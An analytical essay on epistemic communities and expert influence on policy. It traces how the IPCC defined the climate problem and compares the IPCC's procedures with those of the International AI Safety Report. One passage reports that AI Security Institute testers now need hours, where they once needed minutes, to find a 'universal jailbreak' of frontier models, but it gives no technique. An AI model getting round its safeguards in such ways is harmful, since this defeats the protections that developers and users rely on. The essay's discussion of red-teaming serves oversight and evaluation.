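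On this view, generals, diplomats and judges can form epistemic communities as readily as chemists. Cross's example is the European Union's Military Committee, where three-star officers represent their countries. The officers told her that they reached agreement easily, and in 2005 they helped to write a long-term plan for European defence, which member governments accepted. When an officer's government sends instructions that go against the consensus, the officer sometimes stays away from the meeting and lets a deputy read them out. This is all good evidence of cohesion but weaker evidence of influence, since governments may have accepted the plan because it suited them.

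Cross also disagrees with Haas about crises. She argues that uncertainty is normal in world politics, so experts may influence policy gradually and all the time. A crisis may give them access to ministers, but it does not make ministers more likely to agree with them. Cross also does not think it matters whether a government created the group, because an official committee can become an epistemic community if its members begin to act on shared views of their own.

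Dunlop asks what officials learn from experts. She separates control over the means of a policy, such as the facts and methods behind it, from control over its ends. A minister who has already decided to ban a pesticide might ask toxicologists only how quickly farmers could stop using it. The toxicologists may teach the minister a great deal without changing what the government wants. If the minister asks them whether there is a problem at all, the toxicologists have a chance to influence the ends too.

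Officials also learn from experts for different reasons. They may want a policy that works, or they may come to share the experts' outlook. They may also want a political advantage or an appearance of authority, or consult experts out of habit. In Dunlop's study of growth hormones in farming, European Commission officials first used their experts in a calculating way and later began to adopt the experts' outlook.

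In a 2004 article, *When does power listen to truth?*, Haas discussed *usable knowledge*, meaning accurate knowledge that politicians can act on. According to Cross, Haas argued that expertise is most powerful when people believe the experts have integrity and are free from political interference. This is a reason to let scientists reach agreement among themselves before politicians join in.

The Global Environmental Assessments project, whose results Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson published in 2006, makes that advice look too simple. The project found that an assessment's influence depends on how its users judge it:

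- *Salience* is whether they think it bears on decisions they have to make.
- *Credibility* is whether they think its facts and causal claims are sound.
- *Legitimacy* is whether they think the process was fair and took account of their concerns and values.

Different users can judge the same document differently, and trying to improve one quality can damage another. If governments nominate the authors, more governments may accept the process as fair, but some readers will doubt the science. If scientists work alone, they may produce excellent work that doesn't address the questions ministers have.

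### Do powerful states just choose the experts they like?

The main objection to Haas is that experts matter only when a powerful government wants them to. The political scientist Ronald Krebs, whose criticism Cross summarises, accepts that experts might dominate decisions on technical matters such as the consequences of pollution, but doubts that leaders depend on them for the basic questions of international politics. Dunlop distinguishes communities that grew up in the research world from "governmental" ones, whose members officials select to justify a decision or to calm an emotive dispute. Where officials do that, the government knows what it wants before it chooses the experts, which is the reverse of the order Haas describes.

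Haas concedes much of this. He writes that expert networks influence the form of policies, but that the distribution of power strongly affects how far states act on the experts' preferences. He replies that leaders have to know what the national interest is before they can choose experts to serve it, and when a problem is unfamiliar, they often do not know. Experts whom a government calls in for political reasons may also move policy in a direction the government never intended.

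A related criticism is that experts merely pass on the assumptions of the society that trained and paid them. Haas thinks this goes too far, because different experts come under different pressures and some resist them. Atmospheric scientists who worked for companies stuck to their findings on ozone even though these went against their employers' immediate interests. C. Everett Koop, the American surgeon general, personally opposed abortion but refused to oppose it publicly on medical grounds.

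Haas's reply makes the theory more plausible for the first few years of a policy problem than for the later fights over who should pay. Once ministers know which industries a policy would hurt, they can look for, and often find, experts who will defend those industries. In the dispute over growth hormones, Dunlop found that expert groups in Europe and the United States interpreted the same evidence differently, and each side used its own group to justify its policy.

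### Predictions for a scientific assessment

Haas's theory and the later revisions lead to predictions that anyone can check against a scientific assessment of climate, AI or another subject:

1. Governments' own texts should move towards the experts' account of the problem after the experts become active. If the same account was already in those texts, the experts may have taken it from the governments.
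2. Governments with members of the network in advisory or regulatory posts should move sooner and further than similar governments without them.
3. The assessment should affect technical questions, such as how to measure a hazard, more than questions about who bears the cost or which country gains an advantage.
4. The experts' definition should survive a change of government where they or their allies hold lasting posts, and fade more quickly where they do not.
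5. A government that thinks the process was unfair, or that the findings have no bearing on its own decisions, should make little use of them even if it cannot fault the science.
6. When a powerful sponsor changes its policy and the evidence stays the same, the experts should keep to their account. If they change it to suit the sponsor, the critics are right about that case.

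## How did the IPCC come to define the climate problem?

Haas doubts that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a good example of his theory, largely because of how governments set it up, even though scientists worried about climate change before ministers did. Warrilow (2017), who advised the British government on climate science for 28 years, writes that scientists first alerted politicians to the threat, as they may also have done with the ozone layer.

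### From Villach to the panel

A 1985 meeting in Villach, Austria, brought together 89 people from 29 countries. Hughes (2024), in *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, describes how the meeting moved from calls for more research to calls for political action. The participants agreed that the first half of the 21st century would bring a larger rise in global mean temperature than any in human history, and that energy policy could strongly affect its speed and size. They attended as individuals, so their agreement did not bind any government.

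Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), wanted a climate treaty immediately and wrote to the American secretary of state to urge action. In *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, Agrawala (1997) thinks the evidence on climate change was probably at least as strong as the evidence on ozone had been when governments signed their first ozone convention. But a serious response might mean rebuilding the energy sector of most economies, and no group of influential governments was pushing for a treaty.

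Tolba's letter divided the US government. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty, but the White House thought the evidence was too weak to justify expensive policies. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. Agrawala suspects resentment also played a part, since the department was running its own climate assessment and competing for the same scientists.

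The agencies compromised on an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. This gave opponents of action more time and supporters a way to draw other governments towards a treaty. The United States had great influence at the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), whose executive council called for such a body in mid-1987. WMO and UNEP jointly sponsored the IPCC, which held its first session in November 1988.

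The events of summer 1988, which some accounts credit for the IPCC's creation, came a year after WMO decided to create it. That June, the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that the warming of the 1980s was almost certainly not a chance event, and a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in emissions by 2005. These events can explain the attention the IPCC received, but not its creation.

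An expert group on greenhouse gases had existed since 1986, but it had no money and no duty to report to governments. One observer compared its members to private consultants. *Origin and Design* (Skodvin, 2022) gives another reason for involving governments. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first chair, told a sceptical colleague that many developing countries did not trust assessments if their own scientists and policymakers had not taken part.

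### What the 1990 report settled

The IPCC divided its work among three groups. Britain chaired the group on science, the Soviet Union the group on impacts, and the United States the group on responses. Their first report came out in 1990, and two years later governments agreed on the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change at Rio de Janeiro. *A Model at its Limits* (Bremer and Wagner, 2025), a study based on interviews with nine IPCC authors, credits the report with a decisive role in the convention. The IPCC's process may have mattered as much as the text. Jean Ripert, who chaired the treaty negotiations, told Agrawala that the IPCC had educated many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate.

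Developing countries also changed the IPCC's job in 1990. Some feared that Western dominance of climate science would let Western governments dictate climate policy too. According to Pearce and Mahony's *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, governments therefore moved the treaty talks to a separate committee, and the IPCC went back mainly to assessment. Since then, the IPCC has had to be "policy-relevant" but never "policy-prescriptive".

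Over the following years, some parts of the problem definition became fixed and others did not:

| Part of the definition | Became fixed | Stayed in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | The global average temperature is rising | How much warming is too much |
| Cause | Greenhouse gases that people emit | How far to single out carbon dioxide and fossil fuels |
| Who is responsible | National governments, each for its country's emissions | Whether to count past emissions, emissions per person or national income |
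| Remedy | Countries reduce their totals | How fast, who pays, and how much effort should go into adapting |

Bremer and Wagner write that the IPCC already attributed climate change to human activity in its 1990 report, but gradually became much more certain of this in later reports.

Pearce and Mahony draw on Chris Russill's account of a struggle in the 1980s between scientists who wanted to detect and manage a global trend and others who wanted to manage the risks that climate poses to particular places. The global approach won, although the local one is more useful to a farmer in a drought. One reviewer of a later IPCC draft also suggested grouping emissions by rich and poor people, or by multinational company, instead of by country.

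### How the IPCC writes a report

Governments take part at almost every stage except the writing of the chapters:

1. *Outline.* Experts and officials draft a list of chapters and topics, and governments approve it. Some have used this stage to oppose terms such as "fossil fuel".
2. *Authors.* Governments and other organisations nominate experts. The elected leaders of each working group, who are themselves government nominees, choose the writing teams.
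3. *Review.* Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments on the final one, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) sets out. For the 1995 report on impacts, about 700 experts from 58 countries took part in the first round alone.
4. *Approval.* Governments agree each sentence of the Summary for Policymakers, a document of roughly 30 pages. This is *line-by-line approval*.

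Governments "accept" the long chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account, without discussing the wording. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), authors may then make only editorial corrections and changes that keep the chapters consistent with the approved summary.

Authors also have to use *calibrated language*, standard terms for how sure they are. De Pryck and Hulme's *A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2022) reproduces the two scales for these terms. One rates confidence by the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. The other ties words to probabilities, so that "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Pearce and Mahony cite studies in which readers, especially those without scientific training, did not fully understand these terms.

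Government delegates understand the IPCC's likelihood terms well enough to argue over them. In 2007 the draft stated that greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming. China and Saudi Arabia proposed weakening this, for example by deleting "very". The word stayed in; deleting it would have lowered the minimum probability by 24 percentage points.

The search for consensus can also make a report too cautious. New models available for the 2007 report suggested that the sea could rise much faster than earlier assessments had projected. The authors could not agree on how far to trust these results because the methods were new, so they left the results out of the headline estimates, though an engineer designing a sea wall would probably have wanted to know about them.

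### The figures that governments deleted in 2014

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for developed countries only. By 2014, governments were negotiating its successor, and the division between developed and developing countries was contested. The IPCC's working group on reducing emissions was then finishing a report. Its draft summary included figures that grouped countries by income, which would separate fast-growing middle-income emitters from the poorest countries.

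Hughes's *The Politics of Approval* (2024) follows the dispute from the outline onwards. Many developed countries wanted IPCC authors to assess how to group countries, but large emitters among the developing countries resisted. The same division appeared in comments on the final draft, where the choice of figures affected which countries looked responsible. One reviewer rejected a statement that developed countries bore much of the responsibility for climate change, because developing countries had produced 48% of emissions between 1850 and 2010. China's government complained that the summary highlighted emissions growth from 2000 to 2010 and neglected the longer record and emissions per person.

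An approval session usually lasts about five days. Staff project the text on a screen, delegates ask for changes, and authors judge whether each change fits the underlying chapters. If delegates cannot agree, the chair sends them to a smaller "contact group" with some of the authors. In this case the contact group met over three days and failed to reach agreement.

Governments then deleted four figures and all the related paragraphs. Opponents of the income groups said they worried that policymakers would use the summary in the treaty talks. Authors responded by publishing the deleted figures in *Science*. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck (2022) records their complaint that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers.

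Governments could not rewrite the chapters or add a grouping to the summary that the chapters did not support. But a delegate who wants to delete an accurate figure does not need to show that anything is wrong with it. An approved summary is therefore better evidence that its statements are sound than that nothing important is missing.

Having allies also helps an objector. At a session in Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia repeatedly objected to text that authors and other delegates had worked out in a contact group the Saudis had not attended. It withdrew its objection when it faced being the only country named in a dissenting footnote. In 2014 there were too many governments on each side for that kind of pressure to work.

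Most government comments are less dramatic than these. De Pryck, who has observed the sessions, finds that the majority make the summary clearer.

### Did scientists persuade governments?

On one reading, the IPCC was the achievement of an epistemic community, Haas's term for a group of experts who share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. The scientists at Villach explained the cause of climate change, warned governments and then took official posts, and Bolin chaired the new panel. Hughes quotes the political scientist Matthew Paterson, who saw the IPCC as "the epistemic community at its most organised". Governments also accepted the scientists' account of the cause far more readily than any account of who should pay, which fits Haas's idea.

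Haas is less impressed, arguing that some governments created the IPCC to regain control after the scientists had pushed climate change up the agenda too quickly for them. Governments elect the panel's chair, for instance, so they can keep an effective member of the scientific community out of the post. Haas concludes that they designed the panel "to keep science on a tight leash". Haas also thought from early on that American resistance, the cost of action and the uneven distribution of that cost would limit what expert agreement could achieve.

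It is also unclear how far the scientists shared a policy aim. Hughes cites Wendy Franz's finding that many were unwilling to turn their results into policy proposals because they feared losing scientific authority. In *The Development of an International Agenda*, Franz traces the calls for action to several policy and science "entrepreneurs", whose conclusions came at the same time as extreme weather in the United States and the successful ozone negotiations.

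The political scientist Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen argued more harshly in 1994 that research institutions benefit when a problem is alarming enough to attract money and uncertain enough to need more study. She also argued that governments could use the scientists' advice to justify energy policies they wanted for other reasons. The rivalry between the Department of Energy and the organisers of Villach shows that institutional interests were real. But an interest in funding does not make a finding false, and the IPCC's growing certainty about the human cause is hard to reconcile with the claim that scientists benefit from uncertainty.

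A different kind of explanation is *co-production*, the view that scientific knowledge and political order shape each other and neither comes first. Clark Miller, whose account Hughes summarises, points out that in the early 1960s "climate" mostly meant long-term weather patterns in a locality or region. By the late 1980s, scientists with computer models of the whole atmosphere treated it as one global system. Miller argues that international organisations, which have authority over global problems, could take up climate change only once people saw it as global. The IPCC then strengthened both this global view of climate and the institutions built around it.

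Steven Bernstein argues that environmental ideas won wide acceptance only when they were compatible with free markets and growth. After its early years, the IPCC's third working group took on more economists and focused more on cost-effective policies, mainly to be more useful to governments. The Kyoto Protocol let countries trade emission allowances. Hughes examines who has the money and staff to take part, and finds that the countries that invest most in the IPCC have the most say over what it writes.

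The 1.5°C limit is the clearest case of governments and scientists influencing each other. Few scientists had studied it as a target before 2015, when governments included it in the Paris Agreement, partly in response to a campaign by Caribbean and other vulnerable states. Governments then asked the IPCC for a report on the limit, which became a major subject of research.

Co-production explains the form of the definition better than Haas's theory does, but its influence can be overstated. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere wherever people emit it, so scientists would have needed a global account under almost any political order. Bremer and Wagner make the related point that if the evidence for warming is unequivocal, the basic findings should not depend on which techniques researchers chose. But physics does not explain why governments count emissions by country instead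 of by company or household. Scientists identified the cause of warming, and the existing system of states and international organisations did much to determine who would have to respond.

### Whose knowledge counts?

Critics have long complained that natural scientists defined the problem too narrowly. Pearce and Mahony note that economics is well represented in the IPCC but the other social sciences are not, even though people both cause climate change and suffer from it. Scientists can use a climate model to estimate how much a country's emissions add to warming, but not to explain why voters reject a fuel tax.

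The other common complaint is that poorer countries have too little influence. In an essay for the *Green European Journal*, De Pryck reports that researchers from the Global South made up only a third of the contributors to the sixth assessment, which the IPCC completed in 2023. The drafters of the summaries came from an even narrower group of countries. By Hughes's count, 14 countries supplied 60% of them for the fifth and sixth assessments, and the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied 34%.

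Delegation sizes at approval sessions are also uneven. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of five sessions on the final synthesis reports, 59% sent a single delegate on average. One person cannot attend two contact groups at once, or easily keep going through the all-night meetings at the end. How much a country speaks does not depend only on money, though. During the sixth assessment, India made 15% of the recorded interventions with a fairly small delegation, while Japan, with a much larger one, spoke far less.

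The imbalance has affected what the reports contain. For the 1995 assessment, authors included estimates that valued a life in a rich country more highly than one in a poor country. Developing countries refused to accept this, and the IPCC had to hold an extra session. Adaptation, which is urgent for many poor countries, got serious attention only in the third assessment, in 2001, after scientists from the Global South pressed for it.

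The IPCC has made several changes in response. Since 1989, it has helped pay for some delegates from developing countries. From the second assessment onwards, it has had to support at least one author from a developing country on every chapter, according to *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority* (Hughes, 2024). It used its 2007 Nobel Peace Prize money for scholarships, and its two most recent assessments brought in more women, younger researchers and indigenous knowledge. It also reformed its procedures after critics found that the 2007 report had wrongly warned that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035.

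These measures let more people take part, but they do much less to change the research that authors assess. Rich countries pay for most climate science, and there is still little data on some of the most vulnerable regions. An author from such a region can point out the gap but cannot assess studies that nobody has done.

### Agreement without enough action

Governments have approved the summaries of six assessments, and few now question that humans are causing climate change. Emissions still rose throughout that period. The American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* credits the IPCC's findings with driving governments to make the Paris pledges of 2015, but says that much more remained to be done even after governments strengthened the pledges in 2021.

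Haas blames government control over the scientists, and believes that scientists with more independence would have produced more usable advice. Agrawala's comparison with ozone suggests a simpler reason: replacing the world's energy supply costs far more than replacing the propellant in spray cans. De Pryck thinks the IPCC's consensus process is part of the problem, because a text that every government can approve tends to avoid blaming any of them. Some of the IPCC authors whom Bremer and Wagner interviewed now want permission to say which policies are needed.

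Clearer advice might help, but a government that dislikes the conclusion can still ignore it. When governments approved the summary of the report on 1.5°C in 2018, the United States had a statement added to the minutes that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference later that year, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report.

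## How closely does the AI report follow the IPCC's way of working?

Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, told an audience in February 2026 that the International AI Safety Report is "kind of trying to be like the IPCC report" for AI. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026).

The comparison with the IPCC predates the report. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI and suggested the IPCC as a possible model. In October 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an "International Panel on AI Safety", which an opinion piece on Fox News later criticised. In February 2024 the UK government announced the AI report's guiding principles and said they drew on best practice at bodies such as the IPCC.

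Both reports review existing research, aim for objectivity and leave policy recommendations to others. However, governments have less power over the text of the AI report. They take part in most stages of producing an IPCC report, but they can only comment on the AI report and don't decide its content.

### How the AI report gets written

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules in 33 numbered points. They give the Chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, including the wording of the final version. Britain commissioned Bengio as Chair with the support of the other governments at Bletchley.

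For the 2026 edition, Bengio worked with two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Another 24 researchers served as senior advisers, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the senior advisers, the Expert Advisory Panel, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Bengio and colleagues write that the writers took up comments "where appropriate", so the writers decided which comments to use.

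The same holds for the panel, although governments nominate most of its members. A July 2025 list of the people advising Bengio includes Canada's chief science adviser, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a senior Sony executive nominated by Japan, and a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. By February 2026, the United States had no nominee. Members are also responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries. Under the 2024 rules they meet at least twice for each report, and the 2026 edition describes their contribution as "technical feedback only".

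If panel members cannot agree, the Chair decides. Members who still object can have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's representative added a short dissent to the interim report, expressing concern that the general tone was "excessively negative". On another occasion, Irish experts objected that drafts paid too little attention to human rights. The representative, Ciarán Seoighe, says in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* that the team addressed this in later versions.

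The secretariat had nine staff at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila for the 2026 edition. Under the rules, it advises the Chair on whom to recruit, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. Some of this work requires judgment. The IPCC gives part of it to specially chosen experts called Review Editors, who guide the authors in dealing with comments, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IPCC Key points for understanding its role and functioning*.

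The UK government (2025) agreed with participating countries to provide the report's secretariat until they settle on a long-term international home. It says the Chair and the panel agreed on the report's procedures, but Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) write in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that Britain established them unilaterally. Both accounts could be true if the panel accepted rules that Britain had already drafted.

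At the IPCC, by contrast, member governments take all major decisions in plenary sessions, as the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures* sets out.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | Member governments, in plenary | Britain, with the support of governments at Bletchley |
| Who sets the scope | Governments approve the outline | The Chair |
| Who picks the authors | Elected leaders of each working group, from nominees | The Chair, with advice from the secretariat |
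| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The Chair and writers |
| How often it appears | Every five to seven years | About once a year, with Key Updates in between |
| What evidence counts | Mainly peer-reviewed research | Sources that the writers judge to be of high quality, with or without peer review |
| How authors express uncertainty | Standard terms, some tied to probabilities | Ordinary language, lists of evidence gaps, forecasts and scenarios |
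| Whether it recommends policy | No | No |

### What governments lose when they don't approve the text

The interim report came out six months after the Bletchley summit. An IPCC-style cycle started there would not produce its first report until between late 2028 and late 2030. Line-by-line approval accounts for only part of that delay. The IPCC also covers a larger literature, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that the IPCC's long cycles leave time for extensive review of drafts.

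Independence also protects the content. Delegations cannot remove an accurate figure from the AI report for making a group of countries look bad, as they did with the IPCC's income groups in 2014. The writers can also discuss possible futures that governments would struggle to agree on. The 2026 edition includes four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Pouget and colleagues had argued two years earlier that such forecasts are easier to politicise when governments help with the drafting.

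The drawback is that no state has agreed to the report's wording. The International AI Safety Report includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, or even those of the Chair. An official who nominated someone to comment on the report can easily claim never to have accepted its findings, which is harder for an official who approved the IPCC's summary.

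Approval does not guarantee that governments will accept an assessment. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) describes a review of agricultural science that involved over 400 experts between 2005 and 2008. The review's reports favoured farming methods based on ecology and criticised industrial agriculture, and countries including the United States, Canada and Australia rejected the result. Those governments at least had to take a position, whereas a government that dislikes the AI report can ignore it.

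The difference in how scope is decided matters most for how the problem is defined. Bengio could consult governments but did not need their consent to drop bias, privacy, copyright and three other topics from the 2026 edition. Under IPCC rules, a country that considered copyright central to the AI problem could have argued in the plenary to keep it. This might have made the list of topics more representative, or it might have led to a year of debate.

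The AI report's procedure is in some ways closer to that of the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation than to the IPCC's. Governments review the radiation committee's drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues think this works partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards. The committee also has a permanent mandate from the UN General Assembly, which acknowledges its reports in resolutions, and receives money from the UN's regular budget. The AI report's mandate comes from a summit, and its secretariat is on loan.

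### Evidence in a hurry

Pouget and colleagues note that AI researchers often publish important results outside the peer review process because they want the work to have an impact quickly. A yearly report on AI that excluded those results would describe systems that most people had stopped using.

The writers therefore judge the sources themselves. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) lists their criteria as originality, impact, and openness about methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. Openness is a sensible criterion because it lets other people find mistakes. Impact is a weaker one, since a preprint can be influential because it is alarming or because a famous company wrote it. Public health researchers, by comparison, have a common system for scoring evidence before policymakers use it.

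The IPCC's written procedures are stricter. They include an annex on the use of literature and another on handling possible errors (IPCC, 2018). The IPCC adopted its error protocol after mistakes in its 2007 assessment led to an outside review, according to its *Review of Principles*. The AI report's 33 points contain no error protocol, though a yearly report can at least correct a mistake in the next edition.

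The AI report also has no equivalent of the calibrated language that guidance from the IPCC (2017) sets for all three working groups. Its writers must make clear where experts agree, and where and why they disagree, but their rules include no scale for expressing uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, but that definition does not apply here, so a labour minister cannot tell whether the writers mean 55% or 95%.

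There is a case for leaving out a percentage, because it would look more precise than the evidence behind it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* says that it often avoids confident views because scientists are still working towards a consensus. But this argument is strongest for loss of control and much weaker for subjects such as fraud or cyberattacks, where the data are better. The report could use a scale for some risks and explain why it does not use one for others.

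### Companies that hold the evidence

Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Thirty organisations that the report classes as civil society also reviewed it, although one, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry.

Letting developers comment makes sense because they can correct errors about their own systems that outsiders would miss, and they have no veto. The greater problem is that they can leave errors uncorrected. Much of the best data on what advanced systems can do, and on how people use them, belongs to the companies. Pouget and colleagues observed in 2024 that the report relied on published sources and had no way to take in confidential data. Suppose a draft cites a developer's published finding that its safeguards fail once in 100 attempts, while the developer's later, private tests show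 one failure in ten. The company's reviewer can approve the sentence, and no rule requires the reviewer to mention the private tests.

More academic research will not fill this gap by itself. NeurIPS, a leading annual AI research conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet Bommasani notes that there is still very little evidence on something as basic as what people use these models for.

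The AI report is also weaker than the IPCC in how it handles contributors' interests. The IPCC collects confidential declarations of interest from individuals, and a standing committee reviews them, according to Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report*. The AI report's rules call for openness about contributors' interests. The 2026 edition gives affiliations for its writers and senior advisers but lists about 70 informal reviewers by name only.

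The UK government has an interest in the report because its AI Security Institute produces evidence on AI risk and also supplies most of the secretariat. When Clare described the good news about safeguards in February 2026, the example came from the institute. At the start of 2025, its testers could find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safeguards, within minutes, but with the latest models they needed seven to ten hours. The institute's dual role is a reason to move the secretariat elsewhere eventually, though not a reason to doubt these figures.

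Other industries have found ways to obtain companies' private information. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, some of whom recommended NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. That system began because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators. Pouget and colleagues similarly suggest that trusted intermediaries collect company data and remove sensitive details before passing it on. Either scheme would help the report's writers more than another round of company comments, provided developers had a legal duty or another good reason to take part.

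### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

Pouget and colleagues, who drew on an expert workshop in July 2024, think no single organisation can do everything people want from an IPCC for AI. An organisation that includes every country will be slow, one that covers every subject those countries care about will lose focus, and one that insists on peer-reviewed research will miss the latest information from industry.

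Their solution is two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments deeply involved, as at the IPCC. It would cover benefits as well as risks, because many countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers. A second body would continue Bengio's yearly report on advanced AI, with independent scientists in charge and a permanent home. For that home, they considered three candidates:

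- The network of national AI safety institutes has technical knowledge but includes few countries.
- The OECD has long experience of yearly expert reports, but a reputation as a club of rich nations.
- The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, is more independent and more global, but depends on project funding.

The argument for two bodies is persuasive because it does not require a perfect compromise between speed and political support. But with two reports, governments could cite whichever one suits them. The UN later chose a panel of independent scientists who report every year, which is closer to the option Pouget and colleagues had advised against.

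The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise on approval. An advisory council could add dissenting footnotes to the UN panel's yearly report, but could change the wording only if two-thirds of its members agreed. A sentence needs general agreement to stay in an IPCC summary, whereas under the Oxford proposal it would stay unless that majority wanted to change it, so a few governments could not remove an accurate figure.

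Bommasani, who was also a member of the writing group for the 2026 edition, thinks that what is missing is agreement among scientists. Bommasani considers the AI report the best available synthesis of evidence and thinks it can record a consensus that already exists, but that nobody has a proper process for forming one. Velasco and colleagues instead credit the report with pioneering "rapid consensus sprints". Bommasani's description fits the procedure better, because the Chair seeks consensus among a panel of some 30 nominees, which is very different from finding out what the field thinks.

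Bommasani would give the task to NeurIPS, which drew over 16,000 people in person in 2024 and has the prestige to speak for AI researchers. NeurIPS would start with small pilots and borrow IPCC practices such as repeated discussion instead of voting, and standard terms for uncertainty. Bommasani recognises that the AI industry is heavily represented among the conference's attendees, leaders and funders, but thinks that rules on conflicts of interest can manage this. Expertise is a harder problem, because NeurIPS could probably establish what researchers believe about jailbreaks, but its views on wages or biological weapons would carry less weight, since most people who study those subjects go to other conferences.

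Velasco and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and want to widen the range of knowledge. Their brief for the United Nations University makes three recommendations for scientific panels in general. Panels should stay independent and be useful for decisions without prescribing policy. They should draw on social science, local knowledge and the private sector, with protection against conflicts of interest. They need new methods for handling the growing volume of evidence. The brief also praises the UN's choice of an independent panel for AI, though Velasco, who heads AI policy at the UN's technology office, is hardly a neutral judge.

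### Is the IPCC the right model?

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where some experts liked the idea of an IPCC for AI because different groups could build their own models of a risk and a central body could then compare the results. Policymakers could be more confident in results that held across models with different assumptions, and any disagreement would show which assumptions mattered.

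The participants also had doubts. Governments that prefer low estimates of risk have been able to put pressure on the IPCC because it works by consensus, and its reports have tended to understate how fast the climate would change. An AI body would face similar pressure from developers and from the states that compete through them. The AI report partly avoids this problem because it does not need government approval, so states have no formal opportunity to weaken a finding, but developers can still withhold unwelcome results.

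Climate scientists can compare their projections with decades of measurements, but nobody can test a model of an AI catastrophe this way because no such catastrophe has happened. Much of the IPCC's authority comes from certainty that grew as evidence accumulated, so an AI panel could copy all of the IPCC's procedures without gaining the same authority.

The participants did not settle how often experts should update their models of AI risk, but they generally agreed that a fixed schedule is not enough and that new evidence should also prompt updates. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack could trigger an update. The Key Updates partly follow this approach, which would be much harder for a body whose members must first agree on an outline in plenary.

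## Are the report's authors an epistemic community?

The Chair and the writers decide what goes into the International AI Safety Report, so its definition of the problem of AI risk depends on what they believe. If they form an epistemic community in Haas's sense, his theory gives a reason to expect governments to come to share their definition. If they don't, they may have agreed on a text while still defining the problem in different ways.

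Haas would establish each member's beliefs from publications, testimony and speeches, which would take a long time for more than 100 people. It is quicker to start with the contributor lists and the passages that record disagreement. Being listed doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with the report, because its disclaimer applies to individual writers and advisers as well as to governments.

The advisers are a more stable group than the writers. Of the 24 senior advisers to the 2026 edition, 23 also advised on the 2025 edition, but only 13 of the 28 people in the 2025 writing group wrote for the next one. The advisers are also more academic. Seventeen of the 24 list a university affiliation, compared with 11 of the 24 in the 2026 writing group. Several of the other writers work at small organisations that specialise in advanced AI, such as Forethought, Epoch AI and Apollo Research.

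### Shared values

Bengio and colleagues name one belief that the contributors share: people need constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI to enjoy its benefits and reduce its risks. Almost anyone who works on AI could agree with that, including people who think the risks are negligible. Haas, however, had in mind values that give members a reason to act on a particular problem.

The contributors also want to prevent harm, but they don't all mean the same thing by "safety". *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) treats safety as reducing the risks of a technology in ordinary use, including discrimination. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was mainly about preventing mass casualties and huge financial losses, so a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

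People behind both the Blueprint and SB 1047 contributed to the AI report. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office while it was preparing the Blueprint, is a senior adviser. Dan Hendrycks, an informal reviewer, directs the Center for AI Safety, which helped to draft SB 1047, according to *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). Nelson and Hendrycks could each care about both kinds of harm, but a regulator with 20 inspectors would have to decide which kind to address first, and the contributors' common statement would not help with that decision.

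### Causal beliefs, where the disagreement is greatest

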